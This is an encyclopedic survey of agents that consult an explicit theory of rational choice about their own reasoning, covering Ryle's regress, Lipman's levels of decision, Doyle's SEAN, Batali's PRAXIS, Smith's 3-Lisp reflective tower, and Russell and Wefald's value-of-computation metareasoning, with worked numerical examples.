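# Agents that apply an explicit theory of rationality to their own choices

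## What it means to act on an explicit theory of rationality

A theory of rational choice is a general account of which option an agent ought to take, given what it wants and believes. Economists use such theories to predict what people will do, and philosophers argue about which of them is right. In most of this work only the observer uses the theory, as when an economist studies shoppers who have never heard of it. But an agent can also represent such a theory and consult it before acting. It can then apply the theory to its own thinking, since whether to keep thinking, and by what method, is also a choice that the theory ought to cover.

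### Fitting a theory and consulting it

An *explicit theory* is a normative theory of action that the agent itself represents and consults. In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) distinguished satisfying a criterion from applying one, which requires noticing lapses and trying to get things right. A clock can keep good time and a circus seal can perform its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent. Similarly, a bird that forages so as to get the most food per minute behaves as a certain theory of choice prescribes without having that theory.

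Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent is acting on an explicit theory of rationality. Two agents could have made the same choice in every case so far, one by working it out from the theory and the other by habit. The theory causes only the first agent's choices, so if the theory were rewritten, only that agent would choose differently.

Ryle drew a slightly different distinction. Unlike a clock, a wit who discards a weak joke is applying criteria. But on his account she cannot state them to herself or anyone else, so she has no explicit theory.

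### Criteria and decision procedures

A *criterion* defines what makes a choice rational, but it may not specify how to find that choice. A *decision procedure* is a sequence of steps that ends in a choice. Even a sensible procedure can end in a choice that is irrational by the criterion.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She requires a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the venue, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets these requirements. This procedure, called satisficing, stops at "good enough" and saves a lot of searching. It can also lead her to reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and to book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. In that case, she had more reason to book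 the room she rejected, and she would probably agree if someone pointed it out. Her way of choosing may still have been reasonable. Theorists dispute whether a reasonable procedure makes the resulting booking reasonable, and stating that dispute requires distinguishing the criterion for judging a choice from the procedure used to make it.

### Expected utility

Most of the literature starts from expected utility theory, which needs two sets of numbers. A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how likely the agent takes a state of the world to be. To find the expected utility of an option *a*, the agent multiplies the probability of each state *s* by the utility of taking *a* in that state, and adds up the results:

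EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*

A rational agent, on this theory, takes an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with the choice whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the walker values a dry walk without the umbrella at 10, a dry walk with it at 8, a wet walk with it at 6 and a wet walk without it at 0. If she gives rain a probability of 0.3, bringing the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 and leaving it at home has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should bring it. The options tie when the probability of rain is 0.25, and below that she should leave the umbrella at home.

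The formula is a criterion for judging choices. The walker can also use it as a procedure to make her choice, because she has all the numbers and can work out the sum in a few seconds.

### Why the theory and the facts are not enough

In 1967 Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms for expected utility became standard, considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, by the economist Barton Lipman (1991), opens with this remark. The digit follows from the definition of π, which the bettor knows, and Savage's theory requires him to act on everything that follows from what he knows. To comply fully, he would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. *Decision Theory without Logical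 Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) quotes him as inclined to expect paradox but unable to demonstrate it.

The theory assumes that the agent knows everything its knowledge implies, which philosophers, following Jaakko Hintikka, call *logical omniscience*. No real person is logically omniscient. For example, someone can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference and still not know most of the theorems.

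Lipman traces the assumption to the way the theory describes uncertainty. A state of the world is standardly defined as a complete and consistent description of how things might be. Suppose a box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and otherwise holds $200, and that the digit is not in fact 1. Then the box holds $200 in every state, because no consistent description gives that digit a different value. The theory therefore cannot distinguish the box from $200 in hand, or represent the hesitation that any real person would feel. It can represent uncertainty about rain, because some consistent descriptions of today include rain and others don't.

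Hintikka, among others, proposed to admit *impossible possible worlds*, states that are logically impossible but that the agent has not yet ruled out. Thinking then amounts to ruling these states out. This is awkward for Savage's theory, which relies on the agent having sensible preferences after learning that any given set of states holds. Lipman gives the example of an agent who learns that the first of three envelopes contains $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. It is unclear what the agent should prefer.

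His own solution, in the 1999 paper, is to start from the agent's preferences among ordinary options and derive the impossible states from them. He adds that it then makes no sense to ask how the agent could carry out such a complex calculation, because the calculation only represents whatever the agent manages to do. This is a fair defence of an observer's theory, but an agent with an explicit theory can't use it, because that agent has to do the calculation itself.

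### One choice at three levels

The 1991 paper isolates the difficulty with a case in which an agent can take either $100 or a prize worth $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see all 500 digits, knows what a prime number is, and prefers more money to less. It therefore has the theory and the facts that determine the prize's value, but it does not know that value.

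If the agent values money in proportion to the amount, it should take the prize whenever it gives the number less than an even chance of being prime. But a probability of, say, 0.4 measures nothing except how much arithmetic the agent has left undone. A logically omniscient agent would have 0 or 1 in its place. (Nothing hangs on the 500 digits. For an agent with a fast computer and a good test, a longer number would serve.)

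Once the agent is unsure about the prize, it has more than two options, because it can try to resolve its uncertainty before choosing. Lipman arranges these options in levels. Level 0 contains the actions themselves, taking the $100 and taking the prize. Level 1 contains procedures for choosing between them. The agent might divide the number by every prime below 1,000, take the prize if any of them divides it exactly, and otherwise take the $100. It might instead run a full primality test on a calculator. Taking the $100 immediately, without any calculation, also counts as a procedure.

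But the agent may not know how long the divisions will take, or whether the calculator can handle a number of that size. Level 2 therefore contains procedures for choosing a procedure. The agent could try the calculator on a shorter number to see how well it works, or buy a book of algorithms and pick a test from it. The book may be useless, so the agent may want a way to judge books before buying one, which would put the agent at level 3.

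Thorstad illustrates the same levels of decision with a more ordinary example, saving for retirement. A person can decide how much to save this year, how to work out that amount, and how to choose a method for working it out.

### Three regresses

The ladder has no obvious top. Lipman's title is a joke about this, and the *regress of deciding how to decide* is the threat that every decision needs an earlier one about how to make it. It comes from the fact that thinking has costs. The agent should weigh whether a piece of thinking is worth its cost, and the weighing costs something too. Lipman presents the problem as an objection to a practice among economists, who had explained imperfect choices by supposing that people choose the best decision procedure once they count what deciding costs. If perfection is too expensive when people choose an action, why should they be able to afford it when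 they choose a procedure? Going up to level 2 only moves the objection up with it. (His answer is that the levels, if one carries them on far enough, arrive at a set of options that no further level enlarges.)

An agent that could think instantly and without using any resources would never meet that regress, but it could still doubt its theory. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Theorists have built alternatives in response. An agent that wonders which theory to follow needs a standard for choosing among them, and it can doubt that standard too.

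Suppose now that thinking is free and that the agent has no doubts. It still has to apply the theory, and applying a rule can seem to call for a further rule. The classic statement is a short comic dialogue that Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise picks out a piece of reasoning from Euclid and has Achilles write it in his notebook. In substance it runs:

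- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) So these two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise grants A and B but does not yet grant that Z follows. Achilles therefore asks it to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise gladly accepts C but asks why it must now accept Z. Achilles adds D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, and has Achilles write down E, another statement of the same form. Months later Achilles is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count he has recorded a thousand and one steps, with several million more to come.

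In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise has unlimited time and eventually accepts every premise Achilles offers. But it never draws the conclusion, and accepting another premise is no substitute for drawing it. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction that shares the dialogue's title, report that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers have discussed it widely since.

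Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, retold the story with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise and remarked that he had met no successful attempt to solve the puzzle. He thought everyone had misunderstood what kind of thing a rule of inference is. Knowing such a rule means knowing how to move from some truths to others, and a person can learn any number of extra truths without acquiring that ability. He made the same point about chess. A strong player might teach a weak one every maxim she can think of, and the weak player might memorize and recite them all but keep losing. Ryle thought it would not help to say that good players know the maxims "implicitly", since someone could have that knowledge in any form and still use it foolishly.

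In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle used a regress argument against the view that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule and then carries it out. Considering a rule can itself be done well or badly, so if every intelligent operation needed an earlier one behind it, nobody could ever begin. In his 1945 address he compared this to a world in which everyone hopes to borrow money and no one has any. The problem arises first in choosing a rule, since a recipe is no help to a man about to swim out to someone drowning. It arises again in applying the rule to the case, since a soldier can endorse every principle in Clausewitz without becoming a shrewd general.

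The agent with the 500-digit number is in the same position. After working out that the prize has the higher expected utility, it must still take the prize. If it first needed a rule such as "take whatever the theory ranks highest", it would need another rule to apply that one.

Ryle concluded that some intelligent performance must happen without first consulting a rule, and that an operation is sensible because of the way the agent carries it out. He granted that people often reflect before they act, and do so in order to act properly. He objected to the demand for a separate act of considering truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* warns against recasting his argument as one against the more recent view that a mental state of grasping a proposition is what makes a performance intelligent. So an agent can have an explicit theory and consult it often,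 but it cannot consult it before every step, because each consultation is itself a step and would need another before it. Ryle took the steps made without consultation to be exercises of skill, which he distinguished from drilled habit. A plain mechanism would stop the regress equally well, provided that it carries out the rule without looking up another.

His conclusion applies only to the regress about applying rules. An agent may run a primality test fluently, without thinking of a rule for each division, and still have to decide whether the test is worth running. It may also apply expected utility theory skillfully when another theory is correct.

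## Building an agent that can read and use its own theory

A program can store facts about its subject as data while its programmer decides which inferences it draws and in what order, and writes those decisions into code the program can't examine. Such a program can't consult a theory of good reasoning, even if it may fit one. Doyle (1980), in the MIT doctoral thesis *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, thought that most artificial intelligence programs of the time had this flaw. They could not explain why they had done something, and only the programmer could change their methods when circumstances changed.

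### Reasoning as a kind of action

Doyle's remedy was to treat reasoning as a kind of action. If a program can choose what to do in the world, it can use the same means to choose which inference to draw or where to search its memory. His motive was practical, since facts alone give little guidance about what to infer from them, and a program that infers blindly soon faces more possibilities than any computer can search. The program therefore also needs facts about how to use what it knows.

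He designed a program called SEAN to hold all of this information in one logical language. SEAN's concepts are named sets of axioms, and one set can refer to another by name, so SEAN can hold statements about how its concept of a horse relates to its concept of an animal. The whole program is also a set of axioms with a name for itself, so it can formulate questions such as whether a possible new belief is consistent with everything it already believes.

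A belief, desire or intention in SEAN consists of a concept and the reasons for holding it. Doyle uses "reason" to mean the record of an inference step, so if SEAN infers Q from P, the reason for Q is the record of that step. SEAN holds Q only while at least one reason for it is valid. One reason can *defeat* another, making the second invalid, and a third reason can defeat the first. SEAN can therefore give up any belief, desire or intention by defeating all the reasons for it.

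SEAN's skills are either primitive procedures, which simply run, or plans, which specify the desires and intentions SEAN should adopt to get something done. SEAN also holds statements about which skills are useful for which purposes. Its values are *policies*, intentions that it carries out while making decisions. A policy can suggest an option, supply a reason for or against one, or supply a reason against another reason.

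SEAN's explicit theory settles conflicts between reasons case by case, through statements that one sort of reason overrides another in certain circumstances. Doyle did not want SEAN to decide by adding up scores, because he thought that reasons often come from different parts of life whose values can't be compared. He advised against any method that forces all reasons into a single ranking, as most numerical weights do. SEAN's theory is therefore quite unlike expected utility theory, and SEAN may face a dilemma that none of its override statements resolves.

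Doyle illustrates the method with a male robot called Robbie, who is opening a door when he notices a woman approaching. Robbie considers two options, holding the door for her and ignoring her. He first thinks that chivalry demands holding the door, then that a modern woman finds chivalry insulting. The second thought is an objection to acting out of chivalry, and it leaves open whether to hold the door. But it defeats his only reason for holding it, so neither option has anything in its favour. He then thinks of ordinary politeness towards his peers, which is a new reason to hold the door. Holding the door is now the only option supported by a valid reason, so he stops deliberating and decides to do it.

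Robbie still has to decide how to hold the door for the woman. His standard method is to go through and hold it just until she can take it herself. His reason for using this method is a default, valid only if there is no good reason to do something else. But Robbie recognizes the woman as a friend he hasn't seen for a while, and renewing the friendship is a good reason to hold the door until she has passed through and greet her. The default is no longer valid, so he holds the door for her and says hello.

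In a footnote, Doyle imagines that Robbie has travelled back to the early twentieth century. This would defeat the objection to chivalry and make the original reason valid again. Robbie would not need to reconsider the whole question, because each reason has its own record.

Robbie might have gone on to find an objection to politeness, so something has to determine when he stops deliberating. In Doyle's design, deliberating is another action, and SEAN can deliberate about how to deliberate. If SEAN notices that many of its intentions depend on one decision, it can adopt the intention to make that decision carefully instead of quickly. The deliberation procedure therefore has a second order, with its own options, policies and decisions.

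Doyle expected SEAN to take the vast majority of steps "unconsciously", using primitive procedures, without going through all this. He also wanted SEAN to create new primitives by compiling plans it had earlier followed deliberately, much as a person turns a routine into a habit. Ryle's regress argument implies that an agent must take some steps without deliberating first.

Doyle built and tested several parts of the design, including versions of the system that interprets plans and a first version of the deliberation method, but he had no complete working program when he submitted the thesis. He guessed that keeping all these records would take about a hundred times as much space as a traditional program needs. On trivial problems, programs he had written in this style used a quarter of an hour of processor time and all the memory an MIT mainframe could address. He thought the records were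 worth the extra resources because they multiply what a program needs by a fixed amount, whereas the resources needed for blind search grow exponentially with the problem. He estimated that testing the design properly would take machines a thousand times larger.

Computers passed that size long ago, but there was another obstacle. In *A Proposal for Research With the Goal of Formulating A Computational Theory of Rational Action*, Batali (1985) objected that Doyle never showed that his methods of deliberation would terminate. Doyle offered a few heuristics, but Batali saw no indication that they were sufficient, or even valid.

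### An agent that runs on its theory

John Batali was a doctoral student at MIT, and the document was his thesis proposal. Two years earlier, in *Computational Introspection* (1983), he had reviewed the systems of Doyle and two others and stated his view that an intelligent agent should both embody a theory of action and represent that theory to itself. An agent embodies a theory if the theory is the program that runs the agent, and represents the theory if the agent can examine it. Representing a theory is not enough, because a computer that stores a textbook on decision theory represents a theory, but the textbook has no effect on what the computer does.

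The 1985 proposal describes an agent that would both read and use its own theory. The theory has a structural part, which describes what agents can do and how their actions arise, and a deontic part, which determines what they ought to do. The deontic part yields *rational imperatives*, each of which pairs a kind of situation with an action to take.

Batali derives most of these imperatives from precedent. If the agent is in a situation like one it has faced before, it should do something like what it did then. It represents itself as rational, so it can conclude that its earlier action was the rational one. Other imperatives follow from the agent's limits. An agent that cannot weld should not make plans that involve welding, and an agent with little time may have to commit to an action it would reject if it had longer to think.

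Batali wanted to explain how an imperative, or judgment about what to do, leads the agent to act. He called this link *élan*. In his theory the agent's body is a computer, so the agent can control what it does by changing its own program. Once it has an imperative for a situation, it works out which state its program will be in when that situation arises, then alters the program so that this state leads straight to the action. Batali called this *wiring in* the action. When the situation arises, the agent acts without deliberating, but in his view it still acts rationally, because it judged the action rational beforehand.

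Wired-in actions also stop the regress of deciding how to decide. Batali cites Ryle among those who had used that regress to argue against the view that rationality consists in explicit reasoning. Batali defended that view and hoped to support it with a working program. Yet his agent starts much as Ryle thought agents must, by taking some steps without first considering a rule for them. Batali adds that the agent can later examine any of these steps and "unwire" it.

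He was writing a program called PRAXIS to test the theory. It would drive a simulated car through a network of highways using a map that might be wrong, sometimes with too little fuel for long deliberation. Whenever PRAXIS had to apply its theory, it would compare its imperatives with the situation. If exactly one matched, PRAXIS would follow it. If none matched, it would gather more information and try again. If several matched, it would have to choose among them, and that choice would be a new situation to which it could apply its imperatives.

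Batali works through a case in which a general rule overrules itself. He does not say what the driving rules are, so suppose that PRAXIS has these four:

- *Highway*: to reach another town, take the highway.
- *Back road*: to reach another town in heavy traffic, take the back road.
- *Specificity*: if exactly two rules match, follow the more specific one.
- *Exception*: if Highway and Back road both match, follow Highway.

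In heavy traffic both driving rules match, so PRAXIS looks for a rule about how to choose between them. It finds Specificity, which favours the back road, and Exception, which favours the highway, and must now choose between these two. Exception covers only the choice between Highway and Back road, so Specificity is the only match and PRAXIS follows it without further thought. Exception is the more specific rule, since Specificity applies whenever Exception does but not the other way round. PRAXIS therefore follows Exception over Specificity itself and takes the highway, without ever comparing how specific the two driving rules are.

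The process ends quickly here because only one rule applies to the choice between Specificity and Exception. Other rules about rules could have required PRAXIS to reason at higher levels, and Batali had no proof that the process would always stop. He planned to find out by experiment which problems he had to solve for the agent in advance and which actions he had to wire in. In April 1985 he called PRAXIS "far from finished" and warned that the final program might bear little resemblance to the one he described.

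### An endless tower on a finite machine

Brian Cantwell Smith had already solved a narrower problem more fully. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith 1982), another MIT thesis, he set out to build a system that could reason effectively about its own processes. He wrote it as a version of Lisp, a programming language in which programs can handle other programs as data, and called it 3-Lisp.

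Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, explains the requirements with the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what he was doing at the moment of the accident, since a general description of himself would be useless. His conclusions must also be able to change how he paddles. Finally, he needs a vantage point close enough to the events to see what matters but far enough away to see himself.

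Ordinary Lisp did not meet these requirements. An *interpreter* is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. Programmers had long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp, so a Lisp program could contain a full account of how Lisp programs run. But this account had no connection to the interpreter running the program. Smith compares it to a drunk talking about the evils of drink without realizing that he is describing himself.

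In 3-Lisp, the account of how programs run is itself the program that runs them. An interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs the user's program, another copy of the interpreter runs that one, and so on without end. In *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, des Rivières (1983) numbers the levels of this tower, with the user's program at level 0, the interpreter that runs it at level 1, and the interpreter that runs that one at level 2. Lipman's levels of decision also begin with 0, but each of them contains different options, whereas every level of the tower above 0 starts out with the same program.

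As an interpreter works, it keeps track of what each name in the program stands for, which is called the *environment*, and of what remains to be done with the result of the current step, which is called the *continuation*. Ordinary programs have no access to either. 3-Lisp lets a programmer write *reflective procedures*, which run one level above the program that calls them and receive its environment and continuation. Smith gives this small example:

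```
(define THREE
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '3)))
```

The word `reflect` makes the procedure reflective, `env` and `cont` stand for the environment and the continuation, and the last line passes the numeral 3 to the continuation. Lisp puts an operation before the things it operates on, so `(+ 11 (three))` means 11 plus whatever `three` supplies. The program runs as follows:

1. The interpreter at level 1 begins work on the level 0 program. It recognizes `+` as addition and finds that 11 needs no further work.
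2. It reaches `(three)`. The continuation at this point is, in effect, "take the result, add it to 11 and give the answer".
3. It finds that `three` is reflective. It therefore calls the body of the procedure as part of its own code, at level 1, and hands over the environment and the continuation.
4. The body passes 3 to the continuation.
5. The continuation resumes the level 0 program where it had stopped, and the answer is 14.

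A reflective procedure doesn't have to resume the program. Smith's `quit` receives the same continuation but discards it and returns the word "QUIT!", so the addition in `(+ 11 (quit))` never happens. Programmers can also use reflective procedures to define features that most languages have to build in, including `if`.

An endless tower can run on a finite machine because almost all of its levels process only standard interpreter code. When a program never reflects, the interpreter at level 1 processes the user's program, and each interpreter above it processes only the standard code of the one below. des Rivières calls a level *boring* if it processes only this standard code. He defines a program's *degree of introspection* as the lowest level number above which every level is boring. An ordinary program has degree 1. The program that calls `three` has degree 2, because the interpreter at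 level 2 has to process code that the user wrote.

A machine can leave out the boring levels, because including them would not change the result. If it can run any program of degree 1 directly, it needs only four copies of the interpreter between itself and a program of degree 5. It doesn't have to know the degree in advance, because it can begin by running the program directly and, whenever it reaches something it can't handle, start again with one more copy in between. This is bound to succeed for any program with a finite degree, as des Rivières points out.

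Starting again is slow, so he proposes another method. When the machine needs another level, it works out what state that level would have been in if it had been running all along, and continues from there. When the level becomes boring again, the machine drops it. This is the risky step, because code that ran there may have left a "time bomb", his term for something that takes effect only later. In a later draft of the paper, des Rivières and Smith derive a method of this kind for 3-Lisp. Smith explains that the interpreter can run itself without building up a record of unfinished work, so the machine has nothing to store for the levels it leaves out.

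This does not help a program that keeps moving up to new levels forever. Such a program has no finite degree of introspection, and des Rivières thinks it reasonable not to require that it finish, just as nobody expects an ordinary program to finish if it calls itself forever.

Of these designs, 3-Lisp came closest to a finished system. Shebs (1986), in *3-Lisp*, a message to other Lisp programmers, mentions that Smith's thesis included an implementation in an appendix. Smith and des Rivières (1983), in *3-LISP Reference Manual*, were writing another implementation for Xerox's Lisp machines. A course at Stanford used the manual's April 1984 version. The later paper on implementation refers readers to the manual for a correct implementation of the full language.

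### Running a default and justifying it

Every interpreter in the tower needs another to run it. Programs can still run because, beyond some level, the program leaves the default unchanged and the machine carries it out directly. Des Rivières and Smith remark that once hardware runs a level, there is no further program that needs to be run.

But the machine would carry out a bad default just as readily. Suppose the agent choosing between $100 and the prize that depends on a 500-digit number always takes whichever option it reads about first, unless it reflects. It will act promptly and avoid a regress. An agent that compares expected utilities by default would avoid the regress in the same way, so avoiding it is no reason to prefer either default.

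In 3-Lisp it is correct to leave out a boring level because the program behaves exactly as it would with the level included. But leaving out a level of a decision can change the outcome, because the levels are not copies of one another. If the agent skips the primality test it may choose differently, and if it never looks for a better test it may run a useless one. Whether it is justified in stopping anyway depends on how much further thought would improve its choice and how much time and computation that would take, not on the design of the tower.

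A 3-Lisp program could not raise the question for itself either. Smith and des Rivières called the language "utterly inadequate" as a formal model of reflective reasoning, because nothing in it can make an assertion. They also regretted that a reflecting program gets no description of what the program below it was meant to do. The procedure `three` can continue the sum or abandon it, but it receives nothing that would help determine whether the sum is worth finishing. 3-Lisp has an explicit theory of how its programs run, but no theory of what an agent ought to do.

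Batali's agent would have a theory of what it ought to do, and he offers two arguments it could use to justify deliberating by default. The first is that an agent with no wired-in response may be able to do nothing but deliberate. This fails for an agent that could take the first option instead. The second is that deliberating has worked before. This argument from precedent depends on the agent assuming that its earlier actions were rational. Batali concedes that the agent's mistakes undermine this assumption, but he thinks that what it did last time is still probably the best suggestion, especially if it seemed to work.

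That concession matters because PRAXIS was to store each of its actions as a new imperative. If its way of choosing roads made every journey slightly too long, but never long enough for it to detect a failure, each journey would become another precedent for choosing roads that way. Batali expects visible failures to lead the agent to revise its program. He also argues that a wired-in action that turns out badly isn't really irrational, since the agent had no choice when it acted. That may excuse the action, but the agent had a choice when it wired the action in, and someone else made that choice for the actions it started with.

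In Doyle's later work, the agent controls the defaults themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle 1987) defines *rational self-government* as an agent's use of rational choice to guide its own reasoning and internal organization as well as its outward actions. At each moment, the ideal agent chooses the change to its beliefs, preferences and plans that has the highest expected utility. This is closer to standard decision theory than SEAN was, although Doyle still uses plain beliefs and desires, and comparisons such as believing one thing more than another.

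An agent can govern itself directly, by deciding which reasoning to do and how much. It can also govern itself indirectly, by choosing what Doyle calls "laws of thought", which determine the reasoning it then does automatically. The time available limits how rational it can be in the short term. Its constitution, meaning the restrictions on what states it can be in, guarantees a minimum level of rationality before it spends any time or attention. On this view, an agent with a good constitution will do fairly well even when it has no time to think.

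To choose among laws of thought, the agent has to reason about what each would lead to, and its current laws shape that reasoning. Doyle describes the agent mathematically, as passing through a sequence of states that are each a set of attitudes, and he leaves aside most questions of how to build it. An agent that governed itself this way would also spend time comparing laws, so it would need a way to estimate whether looking for a better one was worth the time.

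## Deciding whether to act now or think further

A chess program that examined every possible continuation would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long (Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). An agent that has to act in time needs a standard that accounts for the effects of thinking longer. The statistician I. J. Good gave one in 1971 when he distinguished *type I rationality*, which is maximizing expected utility while ignoring any utility lost by deliberating, from *type II rationality*, which subtracts that loss.

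In computer science, *metareasoning* means reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could choose which lines of play to examine by how much each was likely to improve its move. J. E. Matheson independently published the same idea that year, drawing on the theory of how much a decision-maker should pay for information.

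### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a working method at the end of the 1980s. They treated each computation as an action. It has a cost, like other actions, but it benefits the agent only by improving what the agent goes on to choose. For a single computation:

value of computation = expected value of the best option after it − value of the best option now − its cost

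The agent from the earlier example can take $100 or a prize that pays $200 unless a 500-digit number is prime. If the number is equally likely to be prime or not, the prize is worth $100 on average, so acting now is worth $100 whichever option the agent takes. If the agent runs a reliable primality test first, it can choose the prize when the number is not prime and the $100 when it is, which averages $150. The test adds $50 on average, so it is worth running only if it costs less than $50.

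The test is worth most when the agent thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not. If the agent gives the number a 10% chance of being prime, the prize has an expected value of $180 without the test, and choosing after the test has an expected value of $190, so the agent should pay at most $10 for the test. If the agent is already certain either way, the test is worth nothing, because no result could change its choice.

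Usually an agent can choose among several computations. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the rule that he and Wefald used: keep performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, then take the option that looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can run the full primality test for $20, or spend $5 dividing by small primes, which would expose 80% of the numbers that are not prime. The rule then works as follows:

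1. At even odds, the full test is worth 50 − 20 = $30.
2. The divisions have a 40% chance of finding a factor, in which case the agent takes the $200 prize. Otherwise it takes the $100. That averages $140, so the divisions are worth 140 − 100 − 5 = $35, and the agent performs them first.
3. If it finds a factor, it has nothing left to learn and takes the prize.
4. If it finds none, the probability that the number is prime rises to 5/6. The full test would now improve its choice by only about $17, which is less than the $20 it costs. The agent stops and takes the $100.

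One time in ten this agent passes up a prize that was worth $200. By Good's standard it was still right to stop.

A logically omniscient agent would have no use for these probabilities. Hay and colleagues allow for them by defining a computation as a random variable whose value is its result. The agent treats the test's result as random, even though it is mathematically determined. This approach doesn't require impossible worlds, but it doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. Russell and Wefald derived them, for a program that played the board game Othello, from statistics on how the estimated value of a position had changed when the program looked further ahead.

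### Valuing each computation as if it were the last

The formula above covers one computation followed by a choice, but the agent may keep thinking after that computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's full 1991 definition of a computation's value, which is the expected improvement from performing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of everything the agent does along the way. To apply this definition, the agent must work out the best way to continue, which may take far longer than the computation itself.

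In Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, the remedy is the *single-step assumption*: value each computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. Suppose that the best move found so far has an estimated value of α, and that the program is considering whether to look further into some other move. Looking further changes the choice only if the new estimate, *x*, is above α. The expected benefit is therefore the average of *x* − α over the cases where *x* exceeds α, counting the rest as zero:

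expected benefit = ∫ *p*(*x*) (*x* − α) d*x*, from α upwards

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the new estimate. The program can exclude many positions immediately, because nothing it could discover about them would change which move looks best.

Russell tested an improved version of the program against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks ahead to a fixed depth but skips branches that cannot affect its choice of move. Both used the same formula to evaluate positions. Against a search two moves deep, each side won eight games, and Russell's program examined 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323, about one-sixtieth as many. These results are preliminary and come from 24 games, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent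 deciding which positions to examine.

Russell and Wefald nevertheless called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", and a small change to the prime-number case shows why. Suppose the prize is worth $200 if exactly one of two numbers is prime, and nothing otherwise. The agent gives each number even odds, independently, and can test each for $10. Testing one number doesn't change the odds on the prize, so under the single-step assumption each test is worth −$10, and the agent takes the $100. Testing both numbers would reveal what the prize is worth. The agent would then average $150, or $130 after paying for the tests, which is $30 more than it gets by taking the $100 without testing.

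The assumption can also lead an agent to perform the wrong computation. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot at the edge of a gap in the floor. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but either action destroys the robot if it has misjudged the gap. Unless it is certain, it should walk away, which is worth 0. It has time for two of these tests, and where both answers are possible they are equally likely:

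| Test | "Yes" leaves | "No" leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Am I inside a building? | staircase | staircase, hole, canyon |
| If I drop something, do I hear it land? | staircase, hole | hole, canyon |
| Can I walk around the gap? | staircase, hole | staircase, hole, canyon |

Only the building test can identify the gap by itself, so an agent that evaluates one test at a time starts with it. Starting there has an expected utility of 1/3, and if the answer is "no", no single remaining test can make the robot certain. The best plan is to drop something first. If the robot hears it land, it should run the building test, and if it hears nothing, it should try to walk around the gap. Silence rules out a staircase and finding a way around rules out a canyon, so the two results together identify a hole. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12.

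The single-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule recommends further computation, the best policy also continues. In one of their experiments, an agent had to choose among 25 options with unknown chances of success, and could simulate any of them in exchange for a penalty. An agent using the single-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. Reducing the penalty beyond that point did not improve its results.

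Their own alternative, the *blinkered* policy, considers any number of further simulations, as long as they all concern the same option. It clearly outperformed the other methods in that experiment, which ran 1,000 trials at each of a wide range of costs. It would also solve the case of the two numbers, since both tests concern the prize. It does not apply to the robot, because it requires that evidence about one option reveal nothing about the others, and every test of the gap gives evidence about both descending and jumping.

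The difficulty is especially serious when a program searches a tree of possibilities. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points out that examining a position in such a tree both revises the program's current estimates and reveals further positions to examine. The single-step rule counts only the revision. Griffiths and Lieder used the fact that a computation's true benefit lies between its single-step value and the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain from learning everything at once. Their program uses these two limits to learn a policy for selecting computations. In the example with the two numbers, the limits are $0 and $50 before costs, so a good estimate between them could lead the agent to start testing.

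### Thinking as a decision process

To find the best sequence of computations, and not just the best next one, theorists use a *Markov decision process*. This is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly, and it consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Hay and colleagues make the agent's state the list of results it has obtained so far. In any state it can perform another computation, which costs *c*, or stop and receive the estimated value of the option that then looks best. The value of a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every state, is

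the expected value of (estimate for the best option on stopping − *c* × number of computations)

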